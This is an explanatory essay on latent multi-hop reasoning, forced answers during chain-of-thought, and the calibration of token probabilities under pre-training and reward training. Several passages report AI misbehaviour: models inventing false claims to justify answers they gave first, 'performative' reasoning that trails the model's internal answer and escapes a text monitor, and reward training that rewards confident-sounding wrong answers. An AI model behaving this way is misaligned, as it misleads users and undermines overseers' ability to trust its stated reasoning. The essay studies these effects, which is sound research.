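With four hops, every model was at or near chance. The models weren't short of facts: Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single lookups right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason. (Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it with a prefilled reply, and puts the risk that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its scores at a bit under 10%.)

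Greenblatt's most informative comparison shows the effect of adding a single lookup. When asked for the sum of two facts, such as an age at death and an atomic number, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, as in the Mozart question, it was right 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%.

Whether a model can combine two facts before its first word also depends on where it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning first, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew.

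GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, can do considerably more. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* (2026), gave it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 24 prompts and told them to answer with the very first token. In one group, the model had to find a city's international airport, take the inventor it is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the question longer by describing the city less directly:

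| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 runs of a single question, so the percentages are rough, but Astra clearly gets further than Sol before it fails. Astra's results also vary widely between tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, Astra got 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 77% on competition maths, but only 31% on sudoku and 15% on kenken, another number puzzle.

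Astra's design may be part of the reason. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms...* (2026), part of the model is "looped", meaning it runs the same layers more than once before producing a token. This adds depth without producing more tokens. Subramani suggests that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers, which would help when it finishes a sum only after those layers have first run. Subramani reports that OpenAI credits the model's greater intelligence, not the loops.

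The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how much a looped model can do in one pass. A better measure is the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as written reasoning. Researchers at Google DeepMind first proposed this measure, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops it. The limit from He and colleagues still applies to looped models as long as the number of loops is fixed.

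### What filler tokens add

Filler text, such as a count to 300, can help a model name a Nobel laureate. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced older models' written reasoning with dots and found no benefit, but Brauer and colleagues found large but uneven gains from filler in newer open models. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on sums of two recalled facts. Filler helped only when it came after the question, presumably because a position can only draw on text that precedes it.

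Filler gives the model more positions to work in, but no more layers. Brauer and colleagues saw this by converting the activations at each layer and position into the nearest number. In the two-fact sums, one fact appeared over the early dots, the other over later dots, and the total only in the last layers just before the answer. In the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as without filler, but across more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it.

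The model also used what it had computed over the filler dots. When Brauer and colleagues copied the activations over those dots from one question into another, the first question's answer rose from about the 96th most likely to the 11th.

Filler can improve a three-hop answer when three hops already fit within the model's layers, perhaps by making each lookup more reliable. It can't replace reasoning when the steps outnumber the layers. Filler also makes it harder to treat first-token probabilities as beliefs. Astra's score on competition maths rose by about 12 points with 500 filler numbers, even though those numbers contain no evidence about the answers.

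### Answering first and justifying afterwards

Once a model has given an answer, that answer becomes part of the text it continues from. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions that take several dependent steps, such as whether a number is prime. The models usually said yes or no first and explained afterwards. When the answer was wrong, the explanation often included a false claim that supported it, such as a factorisation that doesn't multiply out. When asked about these claims separately, though, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The researchers called this pattern snowballing. An explanation written after an immediate answer is therefore weak evidence for that answer, because the model may have produced it to fit.

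Later models still justify answers after the fact, though the evidence comes from different tests. Brauer and colleagues cite Arcuschin and colleagues, who found this on realistic comparison questions, using prompts with nothing added to push the model towards an answer. Reasoning models normally write before they answer, which removes the cause that Zhang and colleagues identified. On hard problems, their reasoning also doesn't look like a defence of an answer they had from the start. He and colleagues checked Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and found the answer in the first quarter of the text for 16% of problems and in the first half for 38%. A model could still settle on an answer internally before writing it, but detecting that would require examining its activations.

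Reasoning first can also make errors snowball. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (Gan, Liao and Liu, 2025) uses the term for small errors that build up over a long chain of steps, and estimates that longer replies to school maths problems contained less information per token about the right answer. Some of that may be because harder problems get longer replies, but each extra step is still another chance to make a mistake.

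### Does a model believe what it has not worked out?

Suppose a model can't answer the Mozart question immediately, but gets it right every time it writes out the steps. Does it already believe that the element is yttrium?

One reason to think a model can believe an answer before working it out is that people have many beliefs they have never thought about. Most readers already believed that Mozart never travelled by aeroplane, though few had ever considered it. This counts as a belief because they would agree if asked and would act accordingly. If that is what belief is, then a model that reliably works out that the answer is yttrium already believes it, even though its immediate answer doesn't show this belief.

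The case for saying no is that this would count too many things as beliefs. Someone who knows how to multiply can work out the product of any two numbers, but it would be odd to say they already believe all the results. People calculate because they don't yet have the answer, and the answer can't affect what they do until they have it. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model use a belief to produce its output supports the same conclusion.

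Brauer and colleagues found something very close to this in DeepSeek V3. When the model got a two-fact sum wrong, its activations still contained both facts, but not their total. The model seems to have known both numbers and been able to add them, but it seems wrong to say that it believed the total, since nothing in the model represented it yet. The aeroplane case is different because the answer comes at once, with no intermediate result to find.

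If we draw the line there, the same answer would count as a belief in one model and not in another, because Astra always solves the Belgrade question in one pass and Sol usually doesn't. A row of dots could even turn a non-belief into a belief. It may be better to treat belief as a matter of degree, depending on how much work the model needs to do to reach the answer. When a model will have time to reason before it acts, the answer it would work out predicts its behaviour better than its first token does.

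Opinions are harder to assess because there is no correct answer to check against. A model that writes three paragraphs about the retirement age and then supports raising it may have worked out what follows from views it already had, or may have formed the view while writing.

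## Forcing an answer partway through reasoning

Researchers can interrupt a model's reasoning to check whether it had its answer before it started writing. They record a complete reasoning path, cut it at a chosen point, add a phrase such as "The final answer is", and read the probabilities of what comes next. Repeating this at different points along the same path gives a series of forced answers. The first is the model's immediate answer, given before any reasoning, and the last comes after all the reasoning.

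On the Mozart question, for example, a model might answer bromine when cut off after "Mozart died at 35" and yttrium when cut off after "35 + 4 = 39". In the earlier notation, the forced answer after the first k steps of a path has probability

p(a | q, z₁…z_k, answer now)

Researchers can also let the model continue reasoning from the cut. Counting the answers across a few sampled continuations gives an estimate of the path-averaged probability from that point on.

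### The original experiment

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether models reach a conclusion first and then write reasoning to fit it. If so, cutting the reasoning short shouldn't change the answer. The team sampled 100 chains of reasoning for each question from a 175-billion-parameter chat model, cut each chain after every sentence, and read the probabilities of the answer letters at each cut.

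The results depended heavily on the questions. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the forced answers rarely matched the final one until the last two steps. Reasoning raised accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, but left it at 96% on the easiest science set. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the answers changed more than on any other set except AQuA, but accuracy rose by only one point.

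Those paths averaged four sentences, while newer reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. Researchers now usually insert the model's end-of-reasoning marker before the answer phrase, as in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). In open-ended maths problems, the first token of an answer may be only a minus sign or the first few digits, so *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) lets the model write up to 64 tokens and takes the whole answer from those.

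### Eight continuations against one forced answer

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared forced answers with free continuations from the same points in the reasoning. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and two sizes of Qwen3 with its long "thinking" mode on or off. With the mode off, Qwen3 still writes out its working, but more briefly. They tested the models on the 500 competition-style maths problems in MATH-500, the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, and 164 programming tasks.

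At every tenth of the path, they sampled eight free continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. They also forced one answer by adding "Therefore, the final answer is" and opening the box where models usually put a maths result. The table shows the scores after 10% of the path.

| Model | MATH-500, free | MATH-500, forced | GPQA, free | GPQA, forced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
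| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 70% | 25% | 64% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 74% | 21% | 60% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 75% | 34% | 73% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 76% | 29% | 65% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 22% | 82% | 19% |

Wang and Zhu call this difference the detection–extraction gap, and their subtitle states that models know the answer before they can say it.

Two of the failures come from Qwen3-32B with thinking on, and in both cases all eight free continuations were right. One problem asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The forced answer was 50, and it was still 50 after 80% of the path. The other problem defined f(x) = 2^x and asked for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). Applying f four times gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4. Wang and Zhu describe 4 as the result of the first step, f(1), but f(1) is 2. The model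 may have stopped after the second step, or applied f only three times and then taken the square root of 16.

Some of the paper's percentages need correcting. According to the abstract, forcing fails on 42% of the problems that free continuations solve. But the 208 such failures for Qwen3-32B with thinking on are 42% of all 500 problems. Free continuations solved about 350 problems by the paper's threshold of six correct continuations out of eight, so forcing failed on about 59% of those. The paper also gives this model's free score at the 10% cut as 70%, 75% and 82% in different places, apparently in part because it switches between the share of correct continuations and the share of problems above the threshold. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gaps between forced and free scores are much too large to be explained by these inconsistencies.

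### What the total-variation bound proves

Wang and Zhu attribute the gap to the answer phrase, which they argue pushes the model away from what it would naturally write. They support this with a bound based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

d_TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

Let P be the distribution of answers from free continuations and Q the distribution from forcing. "The answer is correct" is one of the events A, so the difference in its probability can't be larger than the maximum over all events. Therefore

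P(correct) − Q(correct) ≤ d_TV(P, Q)

If the right answer has a probability of 92% when the model continues freely and 22% when it is forced to answer, the two distributions are at least 0.70 apart.

The bound is correct, but it doesn't show what causes the gap. It would also hold if the forced answers were worse because the model hadn't finished the calculation. The measured gap also isn't exactly the one in the formula, because the forced test always takes the most likely token at each step. Suppose the correct answer is −50, and forcing gives it a probability of 45% and gives 50 a probability of 55%. The test would record a complete failure. If all eight continuations were correct, the measured gap would be 100 points, though the real difference in probability would be 55.

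There is better evidence that the phrase itself causes some of the drop in scores. On 100 maths problems, changing its wording moved Qwen3-32B's forced score between 5% and 41%, and GPT-OSS-120B's between 0% and 26%. GPT-OSS-120B's 19% on GPQA is also suspicious, because guessing among four options should get 25%. In another study, described below, the same model scored at least 30% on GPQA with no reasoning when researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. The alternating sum example also supports this explanation, since the model had probably worked out −50 well before the 80% mark.

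### Did the model already know the answer?

Free continuations have a large advantage over forced answers because they let the model finish reasoning. Starting from the 10% cut, Qwen3-32B's free continuations on MATH-500 averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 left in the original paths. A forced answer gets at most 64 tokens. A high score with free continuations may therefore only mean that the model can solve the problem.

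The natural control is to start with no reasoning. If the first tenth of the path contained the answer in some hidden form, continuing from it should work much better than starting over. Wang and Zhu report this control in an appendix, using problems the model could solve. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B scored 87.6% when it started over and 89.0% when it continued from the first tenth of the path. On GPQA, the first tenth added between 0.2 and 3.4 points, depending on the model.

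By the paper's test, the model "knew" almost as many answers before it had written anything. This is a very weak sense of knowing, like saying that a model knows the answer to the Mozart question if it can reliably work it out. The control also explains why replacing 30% of the tokens in the 10% prefix with random ones lowered the free score by only 2.8 points. If the prefix contributes little, damaging it can't lower the score much. Wang and Zhu take the small drop as evidence that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state.

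The control may slightly understate what the prefix adds, because it takes a majority vote among eight answers, which can score higher than the average answer. In a different table, the from-scratch vote scores only 71.8% on MATH-500, which would make the prefix look much more useful, but the score is probably lower because that table divides by all the problems. A single full run scored 82%, and a vote among eight such runs shouldn't do ten points worse. If the model could solve 82% of the problems, then 87.6% of those is 71.8% of the total.

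The forced scores fit the simpler explanation that the model was still working. On 50 maths problems, they rose from 32% after 2% of the path to 91% after half of it, while the free scores stayed near 90% throughout. But Wang and Zhu define the point at which an answer becomes recoverable in terms of behaviour, not internal states. Their practical warning also holds, since stopping the models early and taking the first forced answer lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 41 to 62 points. Their own early-stopping method uses free continuations and keeps the accuracy, but it needs about four to five times as many tokens in total as one full run.

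### *Reasoning Theater*

Reading the model's activations doesn't add an answer phrase or give the model more time to reason, so it can help separate the two explanations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed reasoning paths in three ways at once. They tested GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, on four-option questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

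Their first readout was a probe that predicted which letter the model would eventually choose, using a learned weighted combination of the activations at each token so far. For the second, a forced answer, they ended the reasoning, opened an answer field and recorded the model's probabilities for the four letters. For the third, they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judge which answer the reasoning was heading towards. They instructed it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear indication.

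On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, long before the text monitor could. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor gained accuracy as the reasoning progressed, with a difference of 0 meaning they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

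The probes seem to have read information that was present in the model's activations. They were right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning paths on MMLU-Redux. A probe of the same design trained on random labels was right 28% of the time, about the same as chance. A simpler probe that used the activations at a single token got 32%, which suggests that the model doesn't store its answer at every position.

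Model size also mattered. Probes could predict the final answer much earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, but the probes did not. So forcing an answer can fail even when the model only has to pick a letter.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" if the model keeps deliberating in text after its activations already show a confident answer. Their clearest example is a question about the phrase "New World Order". The probe gave option B more than 90% from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

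This shows that the text lagged behind the activations, but the deliberation could still have affected the answer. A person with a strong first guess may also check it, and sometimes the check changes the answer. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in B rose to 90% as the model went through the options. Then the model wrote that B relied on Python 2 syntax, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Anyone who had stopped the model before the switch would have recorded a confident belief in the wrong answer.

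Reconsiderations like this one were also less tied to uncertainty than the abstract suggests. The abstract says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux paths, however, they made up 2.0% of steps when the probe stayed above 90% throughout, about half the 4.5% rate in the other paths.

### How accuracy changes along the path

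Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut each reasoning trace at every tenth of its length and read the probabilities of the answer letters at each cut. Across three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models, accuracy on GPQA rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace.

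They also tested whether the *content* of the reasoning mattered, by replacing each partial path with other text of the same length:

| Text in place of the reasoning | Change in accuracy from no reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| Reasoning about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |

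The model was therefore using what it had written about this particular question. If it had already determined every answer internally, its own reasoning wouldn't have helped so much.

Ballon and colleagues found a similar gap between free and forced answers. They took reasoning paths that were leading one model to a wrong answer and gave the beginnings to another, usually stronger, model. Given the first 20% of such a path on GPQA, the second model was right 21–34% of the time when it had to answer at once and 43–68% of the time when it could continue. They attribute the difference to recovery through further reasoning, which is also the more natural explanation for most of Wang and Zhu's gap.

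For 7% to 11% of GPQA questions, the answer was right with no reasoning but wrong at the end. Formatting also lowered Qwen3-8B's measured accuracy between 90% and 100% of the path. In 27% of its paths, the model wrote the box used for final maths answers, which pushed the next forced letter towards A.

That seems to be an exception. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) found that letters forced at the end of completed reasoning paths matched the answers the models had given on their own in 98.3–100% of cases. This supports the method for finished reasoning, but it can't validate an answer forced halfway through, because there is no natural answer at that point to compare it with. Carlon and colleagues write that such readings show "which answer is available, not when the model decided".

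Average curves can make progress look smoother than it is in a single chain of reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the largest single rise in the probability of the top answer's first token. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. They call the sentence that produces it the commitment boundary, because the forced answer usually stays the same afterward. The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning for Google's Gemma 4 and after 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B.

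Before the boundary, many paths passed through other answers that the model gave with an average probability of 0.69 and later dropped. These answers are a serious problem for treating a forced probability as a belief, because the model would give one answer with some confidence at that moment and a different one a few sentences later.

To test whether the reasoning after the boundary mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME 2025, a maths competition. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because when the later text was changed, the model could still use the correct working before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues also acknowledge that the later sentences may do something a forced answer can't measure.

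They dropped every path on which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or on which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 50 points. The boundary therefore describes problems that the model had to work out, not the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the answer at the start. They also dropped paths where two answers began with the same token, since those answers share a first-token probability.

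### Recall and calculation

Most of these results make sense if a forced answer shows how far the model has got in working out the problem. On recall questions, the forced answer is often correct even at the start of the reasoning, while on a long calculation an early one is usually a guess or a partial result.

Fixed options alone don't make early forced answers accurate. GPQA has four options, like MMLU-Redux, but early forced answers were poor there because the questions need more reasoning. Early answers can also be accurate on short calculations without fixed options. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cut reasoning short on school maths problems and checked whether the right number had already appeared in the text. Many of the early gains in accuracy came before the number appeared, so the model must have finished those calculations without writing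 them down.

Fixed options make an unfinished calculation harder to notice. If a model has only reached an intermediate result of 4, and 4 isn't on the list, it has to pick something else. In one of Lanham and colleagues' tests, an inserted mistake led the model to a result of 6%, which wasn't an option, and it chose 4.67%. Someone who saw only the letter it chose couldn't tell that its reasoning had reached a different number.

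The studies also define success differently. Boppana and colleagues check whether an early reading matches the model's own final answer, while Wang and Zhu check whether it is correct. A model that starts with a misconception and keeps it would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. Matching the final answer is more relevant to belief, since beliefs can be wrong.

A forced answer depends increasingly on the text already written as the reasoning goes on. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave addition problems to versions of one model from three successive training stages, and had each version answer after reading reasoning written by the others. Accuracy depended on which version had written the reasoning and hardly at all on which one read it. Once the reasoning states the sum, a forced answer mostly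 shows that the model can read it.

Forced answers are therefore most useful early, but an early right answer is much easier to interpret than an early wrong one. If DeepSeek-R1 picks B before it has written anything and still picks B at the end, it probably had that answer available all along. Qwen3-32B's early answer of 50 for the alternating sum doesn't show that it believes the sum is positive, since it reached −50 every time it could continue.

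## How training makes token probabilities calibrated or overconfident

A first-token probability of 70% can be far from the model's chance of being right, even when the question can be answered without intermediate steps and the reply starts with the answer letter. The probability depends on how the model was trained: training to predict text pushes it towards how often the model is right, while reinforcement learning usually pushes it towards certainty.

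### Why predicting text rewards calibration

In pre-training, the algorithm scores the model by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose the training text contains many two-option questions followed by their correct answers. On one large group of them, the model gives its favoured answer 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The average loss on the group is

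−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673, the lowest loss any single value can give. This change only requires lower confidence across the whole group, without identifying which answers are wrong. Since training consists of many small changes that reduce the loss, it should eventually make this one.

As expected, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that base models' probabilities for the answer letters were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, especially in larger models, and that training on human feedback made the calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same contrast in two well-known plots. OpenAI grouped the probabilities of A, B, C and D on part of MMLU into bins and plotted how often the letters in each bin were right. The probabilities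 matched accuracy closely for the base model and much less closely for the post-trained model. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tested, so a loss of knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference.

The same thing happens in recent open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. They ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's.

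| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no template | ECE, post-trained with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
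| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Most of the damage came from the post-training and a little from the template. Because the prompts already ended in "Answer:", openers such as "Sure" are unlikely to be the cause. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time with an ECE of 0.42, which is about what a model would score if it were completely certain of every answer. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but errors this large are only possible if the figures cover the chosen answer alone.)

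### Calibration over meanings

A letter is a single token, so a loss on tokens can calibrate its probability directly. Calibration is harder to explain for open questions, because an answer's probability is split between wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models are calibrated over meanings too. They sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by the answer they gave, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. They took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right. When the model reasons first, this share estimates the path-averaged probability of its top answer.

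Nobody trains base models on this quantity. To explain why it might be calibrated anyway, Nakkiran and colleagues considered a simple adjustment to the model's probabilities. It multiplies the probability of every reply in the largest group by the same factor, e^s, then rescales the probabilities of all replies so that they sum to one. The value of s may depend on the model's confidence, so the factor at 70% confidence can differ from the factor at 90%. In the example above, a factor of 0.643 lowers 0.70 to 0.45, and rescaling gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%.

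They call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Their main theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions *if and only if* it is locally loss-optimal on them. The reason is fairly simple. For a small s, the loss on replies with a given confidence changes by about

s × (confidence − accuracy)

If confidence is 70% and accuracy is 60%, a slightly negative s lowers the loss. If the two are equal, neither a slightly negative nor a slightly positive s lowers it. The theorem holds for any way of grouping the replies, and a version of it covers models that are only close to calibrated.

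Real models may still be miscalibrated, because training might never find the adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model has already made any improvement that is easy for it to learn. Whether this adjustment is easy depends on the question. A model generates one token at a time, and "The" could begin a reply that ends in Paris or one that ends in Lyon. To make Paris less likely overall, the model needs an estimate of how likely each possible opening is to lead to Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has these probabilities throughout the reply, a small additional circuit can make the adjustment.

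They simplify this into a testable condition, which is that the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before writing anything. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct. Predicting the distribution should be easy when the question is the capital of France, but for a long calculation the model usually can't tell in advance what answer it will reach.

### The three predictions

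Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of maths questions. The models answered with a word or phrase or in a full sentence, and on the maths questions they could also be tested on answers given after reasoning.

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer without reasoning. Nearly all of them were calibrated, both in short answers and in sentences. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. This makes sense, since a weak model can be calibrated by spreading its probability across many answers when it is likely to be wrong.

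It also predicts that calibration can break when developers train on something other than log loss. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident, but the effect varied between post-training steps. The cleanest comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies, also with log loss, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

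Finally, reasoning can break calibration, even in a base model. On the maths problems, base models were calibrated when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. Suppose 30 of the 50 reasoning paths end in the correct answer, 42, and the other 20 end in various wrong numbers. If something similar happens on every problem, the most common answer is always right, but the model's confidence is only 60%. Shifting probability towards 42 would lower the loss. But the model would have to predict, at the start of its reasoning, which answer most of its paths would reach, and if it could do that, it would hardly need to reason. The theory predicts only that calibration may fail here, and the underconfidence is an experimental finding. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on harder problems.

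Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's eventual answers to a school maths problem from the problem alone. Calibration was poor where the add-on failed, which was mainly when the models reasoned, but also when the smallest model answered in sentences. I find this encouraging but not conclusive, because the test covered only 15 combinations from one family of models.

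Calibration before reasoning is also a poor measure of what a model can work out. If a base model's immediate guesses at maths problems are right 10% of the time, its calibrated confidence is 10%, even if it would solve nearly all of the problems by working through them step by step. The theory depends on the test questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it may fail on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because people often write the wrong answers.

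### What a reward does to the probabilities

After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a reward function scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it might come from a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer. Developers usually also add a penalty for moving away from the original distribution, p₀, so that the model keeps writing sensible text. With r(y) as the reward for reply y, the training looks for the distribution p that maximises

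Σ_y p(y) r(y) − β Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far p has moved from p₀, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as setting how strongly that movement is penalized. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checked answers.

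The best p follows from a short calculation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, differentiate with respect to p(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β (ln(p(y) / p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026) shows that this is the only maximum and credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023. DPO uses the same formula to train on preferences without a separate reward model, so the calculation applies to it as well.

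Now take Wagner and Abend's biased coin, which lands heads 60% of the time. Suppose a model that must call the toss starts out saying "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40%, so p₀ = (0.6, 0.4). A correct call earns 1 and a wrong call 0, which makes the expected rewards 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the weights are

heads: 0.6 × e⁶ = 242.1

tails: 0.4 × e⁴ = 21.8

and heads gets 242.1 / 263.9, or about 92%. The model has learned nothing new about the coin, and its probability of saying "heads" has still gone from 60% to 92%.

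This is a real improvement by the standard of the training. Calling heads 60% of the time is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of tosses, and calling it 92% of the time is right in 58%. Always calling heads would be right in 60%, but with this β the penalty would cost more than the extra accuracy is worth. After subtracting the penalty, the original distribution scores 0.520, certainty scores 0.549, and the 92% solution scores 0.558. A smaller β makes certainty more attractive:

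| β | Probability of "heads" after training |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

The formula has the same form as the adjustment in Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem, which multiplies the probability of some replies by a factor and rescales. In pre-training, the loss favours the factor that makes confidence match accuracy. In reward training, the factor depends on the difference in reward divided by β, and there is no reason for the result to be calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a basic conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration, and reports that rewarding correct answers makes models excessively confident in wrong ones. In the coin example, any move towards heads from a calibrated 60% makes the calls more accurate and the probabilities less calibrated.

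The formula is an idealisation, though. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* acknowledges that developers' algorithms only approximate this objective. Some training has no explicit penalty, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising reward alone can put most of the probability on a single output.

The reward also applies to the complete reply, so for a reasoning model, y includes the reasoning. The formula then describes how often the model writes each combination of reasoning and answer. It doesn't determine the first-token probability when a researcher prevents the model from reasoning, since an answer given that way may never have earned a reward. Reward training could make that probability more or less extreme.

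When a model is trained on human preferences, the reward may not depend on whether an answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding that reward models often score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct. Training can then raise the probability of an answer because it sounds confident.

### Undoing it with a temperature

If training has made the probabilities too extreme, temperature scaling can flatten them. It raises T in the softmax formula, which is the same as raising each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest average log loss on questions with known answers. For the coin, a T of about 5.9 brings 92% back to 60%.

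But the same T doesn't work for every question. Suppose the model started out calibrated on all of them, and the training again rewarded correct answers with β = 0.1:

| Original probability | After reward training | After scaling with T = 5.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 92% | 60% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |

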